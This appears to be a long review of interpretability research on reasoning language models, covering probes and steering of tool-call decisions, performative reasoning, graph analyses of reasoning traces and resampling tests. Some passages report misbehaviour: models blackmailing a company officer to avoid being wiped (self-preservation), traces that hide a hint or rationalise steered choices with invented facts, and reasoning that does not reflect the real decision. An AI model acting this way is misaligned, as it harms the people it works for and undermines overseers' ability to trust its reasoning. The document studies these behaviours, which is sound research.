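In the grid world, the agent usually settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning trace. Researchers can predict some other choices before the model writes its first word of reasoning. This fits earlier evidence, cited in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), that models prepare for text they have not yet produced. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude plans rhyme words before it completes a line of poetry, and Pal and colleagues (2023) found that the activations at a single token can be enough to predict several later tokens.

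Most work on actions concerns whether a model calls a tool. This decision is convenient to study because it has only two outcomes and the output shows which one the model chose.

### Predicting a tool call from the prompt's last token

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or admit that the available tools can't help. The other benchmark, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), contains both simple requests that a tool can handle and requests that none of the available tools fit.

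The researchers let each model reason and respond, and recorded whether it called a tool. They then trained linear probes to predict the tool call from activations at nine positions, starting just before the first reasoning token and ending just after the last. Each position and layer had its own probe.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. AUROC fell at about 5% of the way through the reasoning trace, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' early predictions agreed with their predictions at the end of the trace more than 80% of the time, and the late predictions almost always matched what the model did. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed a similar pattern, but the early and late predictions agreed less often.

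Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty that the model introduces when it starts to think. The dip may also come from the method. Just before the reasoning starts, the probe always reads the same kind of token, the end of a fixed template, but at 5% of the trace it reads whatever word the model is writing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that single-token probes performed near chance at predicting a model's final answer from arbitrary points in a trace, whereas probes that pooled many tokens worked well. So a model could keep a steady preference while a single-token probe temporarily fails to detect it.

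### Steering the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal influences the action by building a steering vector. The vector was the average difference in activations, before reasoning, between cases where the model called a tool and cases where it didn't. They added it to the model's activations to induce calls and subtracted it to suppress them, testing each condition on 100 requests not used to build the vector. The table shows how often the model's decision flipped.

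| | Weakest steering | Medium | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B on When2Call, suppressing calls | 10% | 26% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B on When2Call, inducing calls | 16% | 38% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B on BFCL, suppressing calls | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B on BFCL, inducing calls | 11% | 32% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, suppressing calls | 10% | 9% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call, inducing calls | 3% | 13% | 21% |
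| GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, suppressing calls | 9% | 27% | 58% |
| GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, inducing calls | 29% | 52% | 79% |

The three strengths were α = 4, 8 and 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where the activations were much larger and the researchers used 10, 20 and 30. As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. This flipped no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model.

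However, the researchers applied the vector both to the prompt and while the model was generating text. The edit acted on every word of the reasoning, so the flips don't show that changing the early state alone would change the action. With Qwen3-4B's reasoning switched off, the strongest steering on When2Call suppressed only 18% of calls, compared with 49% when the model reasoned, and induced 29% instead of 62%. If the decision were already complete before the reasoning, one wouldn't expect reasoning to make it so much easier to flip. The vector may have worked partly by changing what the model wrote, which then influenced the action. Steering only the prompt could test this.

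### Traces that justify the steered choice

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same mismatch in its reasoning trace, then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

Two judge models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared steered responses with the originals and sorted the changes into six categories. On When2Call, the judges agreed on a category for 58 of the cases in which steering induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool. In 53 of these, the steered response invented facts, parameter values or user intentions to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged a constraint and then dismissed it. The judges agreed on 18 such cases for GLM-Z1-9B, all in the same two categories.

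When steering suppressed tool calls instead, the main change was longer hesitation in 18 of the 27 Qwen3-4B flips on which the judges agreed. For example, when a user requested a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model called the search tool after a few sentences. The steered model wrote almost three times as much, discussed whether it needed the state as well as the city, and then asked the user for more details.

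The judges knew which response the researchers had steered and in which direction, which may have affected their labels. The examples still show that a trace can contain a fluent reason for an action when the original cause was an edit to the activations. They don't show that the trace had no effect, and in the "Baby Shark" case the bad argument may have helped cause the tool call.

### How a model decides without a trace

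Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, ran their main analysis on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. The first output token then either opens a tool call or starts an ordinary reply, which makes the decision much easier to trace through the network. Because reasoning was off, these results describe how a model can decide in a single pass, but can't show whether reasoning would have changed the decision.

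The researchers wrote pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb. When asked to "write" a function in a file, the model called a file-writing tool, and when asked to "discuss" the function, it replied in text. The researchers used five verbs of each kind and kept only pairs that produced this contrast, 300 for analysis and 200 for testing.

Gong and colleagues then patched activations from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, one token and one layer at a time. The patch worked at the verb in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching that last token produced a tool call in every test pair. In the mazes, by contrast, patching a single layer never changed the agent's move. The difference may be partly because a yes-or-no decision is easier to isolate, and because Gong and colleagues selected prompts in which one word controlled it.

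Averaging the difference between the two runs at this token and layer gave what they call the tool-call vector, μ. To measure its effect, they used the model's score for the tool-call marker before it converts scores into probabilities. With z for this score, averaged over the test prompts, the two measures are

sufficiency = [z(discuss + μ) − z(discuss)] / [z(write) − z(discuss)]

necessity = [z(write) − z(write − μ)] / [z(write) − z(discuss)].

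Here "write" and "discuss" stand for all the verbs of each kind. The average score was 32.28 on "write" prompts and 25.11 on "discuss" prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector μ to the "discuss" prompts raised their score by 7.39 to 32.50, so sufficiency is 7.39 / 7.17 = 1.03. Subtracting μ from the "write" prompts lowered their score by 7.48 to 24.80, so necessity is 7.48 / 7.17 = 1.04. Either change accounts for the whole gap.

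The word "necessity" is a little strong. Subtracting μ removes a signal in favour of calling a tool, but it also pushes the activations towards the state in which the model replies in text. The result shows that this push can block a call, but not that every tool call depends on the vector.

### The scaffold's contribution

Gong and colleagues found that most of the tendency to call a tool comes from the scaffold rather than from a verb like "write". They removed parts of the scaffold and measured the average probability of a tool call, using neutral verbs such as "handle" and "consider" and verbs of the "discuss" type.

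| Scaffold | Neutral verb | "Discuss" type |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| No format template | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| No tool description | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Format template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The format template, which tells the model how to write a tool call, makes the model very likely to call a tool. The tool description makes the model more selective. Even with the full scaffold, the model never called a tool when the user's message was empty or unrelated, so the tendency depends on having a relevant task.

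Verbs like "discuss" then seem to suppress this tendency. The researchers broke down the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 simpler features and found that those more active on "discuss" prompts contributed more to the gap. Switching off five of these raised the share of "discuss" prompts that led to a tool call from 3.0% to 25.5%. Switching off five random suppressing features from the same layers had almost no effect (2.5%). The five features therefore explain some of the suppression, but the model still replied with text to most prompts when they were off.

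The effect of a verb also depends on which tool is available. "Review" led to a tool call in 4% of cases when the tool wrote files and in 100% when the tool submitted reviews. This is evidence for the link from problem to response, because it means the model combines the request with the tool's description rather than just reacting to a fixed list of words.

### From one-word changes to long conversations

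Prompts that differ in one verb are artificial, so Gong and colleagues also tested the vector in τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated conversations between users and agents with tools. The conversations were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long, and the agent had 16 to 43 tools. They did not recalculate or rescale the vector. Subtracting it where the model was about to call a tool suppressed 36.7% of calls, and adding it where the model was about to reply in text induced a call in 70.0% of cases. Random vectors of the same size reversed 1.5% and 0% of decisions, respectively.

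The vector also suppressed 93.1% of calls on requests that only implied an action, such as a user mentioning that they hadn't done something yet. Six other models had similar vectors, each with its own direction and layer. Across the seven models on τ²-Bench, the vectors suppressed 36.7% to 97.0% of calls and induced 7.5% to 92.0%.

These figures measure only whether the output opens with a tool call, not whether the model picks the right tool or fills in sensible arguments, so an induced call may be useless.

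### Whether the model needed the tool

A probe can also be used to predict whether a model needs a tool, rather than whether it will call one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* defines need separately for each model. The researchers asked each model every question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model got it wrong at least once. They tested two Qwen3 and two Llama models on 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator available, and on 817 factual questions, with a search tool.

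The models often called a tool when they did not need it, or failed to call it when they did. On arithmetic, this mismatch rate was lowest for Qwen3-4B, at 26.5%, and highest for Llama-3.2-3B, at 54.0%. On the factual questions, it ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, and Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when it was needed on 39.0%.

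The researchers trained one probe to predict need and another to predict the call. They read both at the end of the request, so the results probably concern decisions made without a written trace. Both probes worked on arithmetic, but the need probe was weaker on the factual questions. In the late layers at the last token, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. The researchers also compared the actual need for each question with the need probe's prediction, and that prediction with the model's action. Most mismatches were in the second comparison, where the probe predicted the need correctly but the model acted otherwise.

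They interpret this as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. But they trained the probe to predict need, so it isn't surprising that it was right more often than the model's behaviour. On arithmetic, the probe could do well by detecting long expressions and large numbers, which make a problem harder, even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its own limits.

Using the need probe to force or forbid calls nonetheless reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch from 41.6% to 9.4% on unseen arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions.

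In another experiment, the models had to say "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary before they responded to the request. On arithmetic, this changed Qwen3-8B's decision about calling the calculator in 49% of cases, and the model then acted against its stated answer in only 2%. Writing one word therefore changed many of the model's actions, even though its answers were not a good guide to whether it actually needed the calculator.

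### Probes that read the task and not the choice

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) describes a similar monitor for agents that work over many steps. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. A probe on these features predicted whether the next step required a tool, with an accuracy of 75.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. Probes on the original activations were more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0%, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse version because people can inspect its features.

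The probe's labels came from the correct next action in a dataset of recorded agent runs, so it learned what the task required, which may differ from what the model was going to do. When GPT-OSS-20B acted, it missed 34.2% of the steps that required a tool, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of these misses. The probe also flagged 74% of all steps that required a tool in the main test, so it was about as likely to flag a step whether or not the model went on to make the call. One would expect this if the probe was detecting what the task required, so the flagged misses are not clear evidence that the model knew it needed a tool and failed to act.

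The features that the probe relied on most support the same conclusion. Their labels include numbers, measurements, and legal and formal language. In a small test with GPT-OSS-20B, setting the top ten features to zero changed four of the probe's ten predictions. This shows that the probe depends on those features, but Tatsat and Shater did not test whether the same edit changes the model's action.

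### Following an answer through the trace

Boppana and colleagues followed the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to answer.

Researchers tried to identify the model's eventual answer at each point in a trace in three ways. The first was a probe on all the activations so far, which learned how much weight to give each token. The second was to cut off the trace and force the model to answer. The third was to show the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ask which answer, if any, the original model had committed to.

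On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, well before the text monitor could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the monitor's did. A gap of zero means that the answer becomes readable from the model's text and from its activations at the same rate.

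| | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. By their measure, DeepSeek-R1 did this on easy questions and hardly at all on hard ones. GPT-OSS-120B differed less between easy and hard questions, and its reasoning was still considerably performative on GPQA-Diamond. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 revealed their answers later on MMLU-Redux, which fits the idea that a question's difficulty depends on the model.

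The gap between the probe and the monitor depends partly on the monitor's task. It was meant to report an answer only if the model had committed to one, and otherwise return "N/A", so that it wouldn't solve the question itself. If a trace gave strong reasons for option B long before stating a conclusion, the monitor would lag behind the probe. Some reasoning counted as performative may therefore be a model presenting its evidence before its conclusion. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that internal commitment and the written answer aligned on 61.9% of steps on average.

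In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. The researchers also looked at moments when a trace backtracks, reconsiders or announces a sudden realisation. These moments occurred at 2.0% of steps in those 215 traces and at 4.5% of steps in the others. The paper's abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief, but these figures show only that they are about twice as common in less confident traces. They also did not reliably occur close to a shift in the probe's reading. They tended to follow a shift in some combinations of model and benchmark and to precede one in others, and the results changed with the size of the window used for the comparison.

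Much of the reasoning text is unnecessary for getting the answer. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence kept the same share of performance and saved 40% of tokens (30% in the abstract).

### Why an early prediction does not make reasoning idle

It is tempting to conclude from an AUROC above 0.90 that a model has made up its mind and that its reasoning is for show. But the activations before the reasoning starts are a fixed function of the prompt. If P is the prompt, h₀ the activations at that point and A the action, then

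I(A; h₀) ≤ I(A; P),

where I is mutual information. In other words, the activations cannot contain anything about the action that the prompt does not. A successful probe shows that the relevant information is easy to extract, and there are several reasons why it might be.

The simplest explanation for why a probe can predict a model's decision before it writes its reasoning is that the prompt makes the right choice obvious. If a user asks for the weather and the agent has a weather tool, anyone who reads the prompt can predict a tool call. In When2Call, the list of tools is sometimes empty, so it is just as easy to predict that there will be no call. A probe that detects these features will predict a competent model's behaviour well, even if the model then reaches its decision by careful reasoning.

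The one-verb prompts show that a probe can predict a model's action from the wording of the request, before the model has formed a decision. Gong and colleagues used a probe to tell the "write" and "discuss" prompts apart with an AUROC above 0.90 after the second of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. Because the verb determined the action in these pairs, the same probe also predicted the action. But the state that controls the tool call formed mainly in layers 20 to 23.

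Researchers therefore need a baseline that uses only the text of the prompt. If a simple text classifier predicts tool calls with an AUROC of 0.93 and a probe on the activations reaches 0.95, the probe's early prediction is weak evidence of a decision inside the model. In the repeated games, a probe that received only the history of play did nearly as well as one that read the activations. The main results of Esakkiraja and colleagues compare layers and positions with each other, so they do not show how much of the early signal a text classifier would find.

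A text baseline would not show whether a model depends on its reasoning, because a model can have a real early preference and still need the reasoning to reach its final answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* has the most useful data on this. The researchers tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on four tasks with two possible answers. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the last token before the reasoning, and separately measured how much reasoning improved accuracy. The table averages the results over the five models.

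| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Is this sentence about sports plausible? | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The general pattern supports the idea that reasoning matters less when the answer can be read early. On the social questions, the probe was nearly perfect and reasoning brought no gain, so the reasoning probably contributed little.

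The sports questions were an exception, because their answers were quite predictable in advance, yet reasoning improved accuracy almost as much as on the logic problems. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.956 on sports, but replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed the model's answer on 52% of 50 sampled questions that it had answered correctly. The model often needed its reasoning to reach an answer that a probe could predict beforehand.

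A model's answer can still change even when it can be read almost perfectly before the reasoning begins. On the anachronism questions, the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, and every model switched its answer in more than half of cases.

Steering along the probe's direction while the model was writing, as in the tool-call experiments, flipped answers more often than steering in a random direction at right angles to it. In some of the resulting traces, the model invented facts, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and in others it stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Steering had little effect on the one reasoning model tested, so these results may not carry over to models trained to reason at length.

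### The cases where the reading changes

AUROC and agreement rates average over all cases, so easy cases can hide the ones in which reasoning matters. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests. In 85, the wording makes the right choice obvious. In the other 15, the wording suggests a tool call, but a required detail is missing and the agent detects this only while it reasons. A probe that follows the wording will agree with the final choice 85% of the time, even though reasoning decides the other 15 requests.

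Esakkiraja and colleagues report agreement of just over 80%, which is compatible with this. Up to a fifth of the early readings differed from the final ones. Some of these differences are probably probe errors, and others may be decisions the model changed as it reasoned. One could separate them by forcing the model to act before it reasons and comparing that action with the one it takes afterwards. If the two actions differ, the model has changed its choice, whatever the probe predicted.

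Boppana and colleagues describe one such change, in which DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. Before the model began reasoning, the probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model considered the difference between Python 2 and Python 3. The probe's prediction then changed to the correct answer, "None of the above", at about the same time as the text did.

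## Whether reasoning traces follow the structure of the problem

Researchers can draw a trace as a graph of claims to see how a step like the one about Python versions fits into the rest. They can then check whether the trace uses the facts given in the problem and whether its conclusions depend on them.

### A puzzle and a trace as graphs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo own a cat, a dog and a fish, one pet each. A puzzle gives three facts and asks who owns the cat. One solution has five claims:

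1. Ben owns the dog (given).
2. Ana does not own the cat (given).
3. The owner of the fish is the oldest (given).
4. Ana owns the fish (from 1 and 2).
5. Cleo owns the cat (from 1 and 4).

This can be drawn as a graph in which each claim is a node and an arrow runs from each premise to its conclusion: 1→4, 2→4, 1→5 and 4→5. The arrows never lead back to where they started, so this is a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Following the arrows backwards from claim 5 leads to claims 4, 1 and 2, but not to claim 3, which is an unused premise.

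Suppose a model also writes in its trace that Ben is not the oldest. This sixth claim follows from claims 1 and 3, but no arrow leads from it towards the answer, so it is a dead end. Four of the six claims support the answer.

A problem can have more than one correct graph. Claim 2 rules out Ana and claim 1 rules out Ben, so one can conclude that Cleo owns the cat without working out who has the fish. A trace that skips claim 4 therefore differs from the graph above without being wrong.

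In *REASONINGFLOW*, Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) devised a detailed scheme for labelling such graphs by hand. Each piece of text belongs to one of eight classes: context, planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example or reflection. Each arrow is one of 14 kinds, grouped under reasoning, planning and evaluation. In the pet puzzle, "Let me see whether the age clue helps" would count as planning and "Ben is not the oldest" as reasoning. With these labels, a program can search for patterns such as verification, where a plan to check an earlier claim is followed by a step that supports or refutes it.

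The study annotated, as graphs, 30 traces in which the model QwQ-32B-Preview solved problems in mathematics, chemistry and physics. A trace had 44 nodes on average, and 41% of the arrows ran from a premise to its conclusion. Some arrows show only that a reader needs earlier text to understand a pronoun or symbol in later text, so tracing the arrows back from an answer can collect more text than the argument logically requires.

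### Graphs of solved and unsolved puzzles

Labelling by hand is slow, so later studies use language models to extract the graphs. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 on 21 kinds of grid puzzle. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest. The other three models, all open-weight, solved at most 1% of the hardest.

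The researchers extracted graphs from the open models' traces on one puzzle, Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees without letting any tents touch. They used GPT-5.2 to list the claims in each trace and GPT-5-mini to look for the earlier claims each one followed from. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle's clues and solution.

Their main measure is efficiency, η, which is high when a trace's reasoning concentrates on few claims. Imagine one unit of flow, split equally among the claims that have no premises. Each claim divides the flow it receives equally among its outgoing arrows, until the flow reaches claims from which nothing follows. If p(v) is the share of all flow that passes through claim v, the entropy H = −Σ p(v) log p(v) measures how widely the flow spreads. Efficiency is then

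η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|),

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C*| is the number needed to state the solution. In the pet puzzle, |C*| is 1 because the question asks only about the cat. With the dead end, η is about 0.01. Without claims 3 and 6, it is about 0.03. The absolute values mean little in such a small graph, but the detour lowers η as intended.

Across 85 traces that solved a puzzle, efficiency was almost uncorrelated with the length of the trace (r = −0.05). The share of claims that were correct rose with efficiency (r = 0.33), but it fell more strongly with the number of claims in the graph (r = −0.67). Berdoz and colleagues argue that the number of claims mostly reflects how hard the puzzle is, which efficiency is meant to factor out.

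They also compared ten failed traces with 35 successful ones on puzzles of the same sizes:

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 90% | 78% |
| Depth of first error (normalised) | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Efficiency η | 0.127 | 0.055 |
| Claims that support the solution | 43% | 33% |
| Number of claims | 168 | 256 |

In the failed traces, the first error came earlier and the reasoning was more scattered. Ten traces is a small sample, though, and part of the difference is automatic, because when some of the solution is missing from a trace, fewer claims can support the solution.

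The extractor also makes mistakes. When the researchers checked 200 inferences by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the others lacked a premise. If such errors were independent, a graph with five inferences would be fully correct about a quarter of the time. Berdoz and colleagues report that η varies by 1.9% across six extractor models. But their averages for individual models' traces vary more. For Qwen3's traces, η was 0.15 when GPT-5.2 extracted the claims and 0.29 when Qwen3 did.

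### Predicting wrong answers from the graph alone

In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shape of a graph of the reasoning steps is enough to predict a wrong answer. They split traces into steps at words such as "therefore" and "however". They then used Llama-3.1-8B to label the dependency between each pair of steps, for example as inference or background knowledge, and to rate its strength.

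A graph neural network predicted whether the final answer was correct, using the position and connections of each step but none of the text. This type of network updates its description of each node using the nodes connected to it. The table shows how often predictions were right on science questions from GPQA.

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | Earlier tree-based method | Graph network |
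|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

The graph improves accuracy only slightly. For the first model, a simpler network that pooled the same kinds of features, without passing information along the arrows, reached 68.4%. The graph network scored 2.1 points higher, which is within the variation from one split of the data to another. The labels on the arrows seem to matter, because hiding which arrows marked inferences cut accuracy to 63.0%.

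For traces that it correctly classified as successful, the network relied most on the first 20% to 25% of steps, where the models mostly set out the problem and planned. For failed traces, it relied more on middle steps that combined many earlier lines of reasoning. These results describe how the network makes its predictions, so they don't show whether such steps cause errors or whether hard questions produce both the steps and the errors.

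A similar network correctly identified only 7.9% of steps with a serious internal error, such as a wrong calculation. This is expected, because such an error can leave the graph's shape unchanged. In the pet puzzle, for example, the graph could keep the same shape if a model wrote that Ana owns the dog instead of claim 4.

The two studies seem to disagree about what fills long traces, but they define verification differently, so their graphs don't show how much checking models do. Berdoz and colleagues include in verification the claims that follow from the solution's claims, and the additional premises behind them. They found that longer traces devote more claims to verification, relative to the claims behind the solution (r = 0.53). Banfi and colleagues count only repeated steps as verification. They attribute only 6.6% of steps to verification and exploration, and 49.0% to inefficiency.

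Banfi and colleagues compared 95 of the Llama model's labels with the majority vote of three annotators, one of which was a language model. The labels matched the majority vote in 85.3% of cases.

### Looking for the graph in activations

Zhong, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *From Chains to DAGs*, looked for the structure of a proof inside a language model. They used ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic problems with known proofs. Each problem has a "theory", a list of facts and rules such as "Fiona is cold" and "If someone is cold then they are green".

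For each claim in a proof, the researchers gave the model the whole theory followed by that one claim, then averaged the activations over the claim's tokens. A linear probe predicted the claim's depth, which is higher for claims closer to the final conclusion. A second probe predicted the distance between two claims, and a third predicted whether an arrow connects them directly (adjacency).

The probes worked best in the middle layers, and better in larger models. In one example from Qwen3-14B, the graph that the researchers reconstructed at layer 22 contained five of the six true arrows and few false ones. Three controls did much worse:

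- Without the theory, the probes recovered only a weak signal.
- A probe that received word frequencies in place of activations performed near chance on ProofWriter, though somewhat better on school mathematics problems.
- After the researchers shuffled the correct depths and distances, performance collapsed, so the probes weren't just memorising arbitrary labels.

The position of a claim in the text can't explain the main result, because every claim came directly after the theory. But given facts such as "Fiona is cold" appear word for word in the theory, while conclusions such as "Fiona is green" usually do not. If the model registers this repetition, the probe could use it to tell premises from conclusions, and none of the three controls rules this out. Repetition would not help the probe put the conclusions themselves in order.

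Adjacency adds little information beyond depth. In the test data, 90% of pairs one level apart were directly connected, compared with about 10% of pairs further apart. Using the true depths to connect every pair one level apart would give an F1 score of about 0.86, where F1 combines the share of predicted arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found.

Zhong and colleagues also probed claims at the points where the model mentioned them in its own trace. Text position is a bigger problem in this test because conclusions normally come after their premises, so a probe could estimate a claim's depth from how far into the trace it appears. The test therefore needs a baseline that uses position alone.

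The probes recovered the proof's structure better on problems that the model answered correctly, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped considerably. The researchers also steered activations towards the correct graph while the model was writing. They calculated these edits from the known proof, so even a gain in accuracy would show only that this information can help, not that the model normally uses it.

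### Which steps change the answer

Even a perfect graph doesn't show that the answer depended on the reasoning, because a model could guess an answer and then write a flawless proof of it. Researchers have to change the steps to find out which ones affect the answer.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this by resampling, much as Du and colleagues did. They compared the final answers from 100 runs restarted just before a sentence with those from 100 runs that kept it. The counterfactual importance of sentence S is

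D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced by a sentence with a different meaning) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ],

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge.

They applied this to 20 traces in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B worked on ten mathematics problems. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 rather than 0110, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning was leading to 20 until sentence 13, where it started converting the number to decimal and its chance of reaching 19 rose sharply.

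Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 misses this effect, because the model has not yet done the calculation. Across the traces, forced answers made calculations look most important, whereas with resampling, plans and expressions of uncertainty, including decisions to backtrack, had the most influence. The researchers chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, so easier problems might have fewer such turning points.

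Two tests of attention gave partial support. Some attention heads, which are parts of each layer's attention step, focus on a few earlier sentences, often plans and checks. The attention a sentence received from these heads correlated weakly with its effect on later sentences (0.22). The results of blocking attention to a sentence also correlated only weakly with the results of resampling (0.20).

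Zhao, Sun and colleagues use a different measure, the True-Thinking Score. They make small random changes to the numbers in a step and force an answer immediately. To allow for steps that back up earlier ones, they do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with altered numbers in those steps too:

TTS = ½ ( |c(C, s) − c(C, s′)| + |c(C′, s) − c(C′, s′)| ).

Here s is the step, C is everything before it, a prime marks an altered version, and c is the model's confidence in its answer. Suppose a step repeats an earlier calculation. With the earlier steps intact, confidence is 0.95 whether or not the step is altered. With the earlier steps altered, confidence is 0.90 if the step is unaltered and 0.10 if it is altered too. The score is the average of the two differences, ½(0 + 0.80) = 0.40. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would have suggested that the step had no effect.

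On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, a Qwen-2.5 model's reasoning steps had an average score of about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call steps with little effect "decorative", and these included some in which a model appears to check its own work. Of all such self-checking steps, 12% in Qwen-2.5 and 21% in Nemotron scored below 0.005.

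"Decorative" is too strong for many of these steps. The score relies on forced answers, so it can miss a plan whose effect comes later, such as the one in sentence 13. A sentence that only announces a plan may also contain no numbers to alter. The score could therefore be low for the steps that matter most under resampling.

The researchers found a direction in the activations that separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones. When they steered a step against this direction, the model often stopped following errors they had inserted into the step. Steering in random directions had a much weaker effect. This suggests that the score at least partly reflects whether a model uses a step at that moment.

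Zhao and colleagues take the low scores on AIME as evidence that hard problems don't make reasoning more faithful. Boppana and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 showed little performative reasoning on hard questions. Both can be true, because a model that hasn't yet reached an answer may still write many steps that it never uses.

Influence can also be spread over many steps. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the beginning of each trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted runs. Each step in such a trace might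 follow acceptably from the last even though the hint has biased which steps the model takes.

### From puzzles to an agent's decision

In almost all of these tasks, the relevant facts are available from the start and stay true, but an agent learns new facts from its tools as it works, and its own actions can make earlier claims false. Lee and colleagues' labelling scheme reserves the class "context" for text the model receives before it starts writing, so later tool results don't fit. The program Berdoz and colleagues used skips claims about the current, partly filled grid. These made up at most 14% of claims on average for any model and puzzle size, but an agent's reasoning would probably contain many more claims about the current state.

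Macar and colleagues also studied a simulated email agent, a setting closer to agent work. The agent reads that a company's chief technology officer is having an affair and plans to wipe the agent at 5 pm. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and resampled them sentence by sentence to test whether sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" led to the blackmail.

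Simple resampling is unreliable here because a model often returns to an idea after the researchers remove it. They therefore kept resampling until the idea did not reappear, and called the number of attempts this took the idea's resilience. They also calculated a stricter version of counterfactual importance, using only runs in which the idea never reappeared.

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually taking one to four attempts. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would mean a shift of roughly two to four percentage points in an even choice between two outcomes. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

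However, the stricter measure is biased towards planning sentences. A run in which no plan for blackmail ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail, so keeping only those runs makes the plan look influential almost by definition. The same bias would tend to exaggerate the effect of self-preservation sentences, which makes their tiny scores more convincing. But the result concerns only what the model wrote about survival. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt, and the threat could have influenced the model without those sentences. Macar and colleagues likewise don't treat their finding as definitive evidence about whether models act to preserve themselves.

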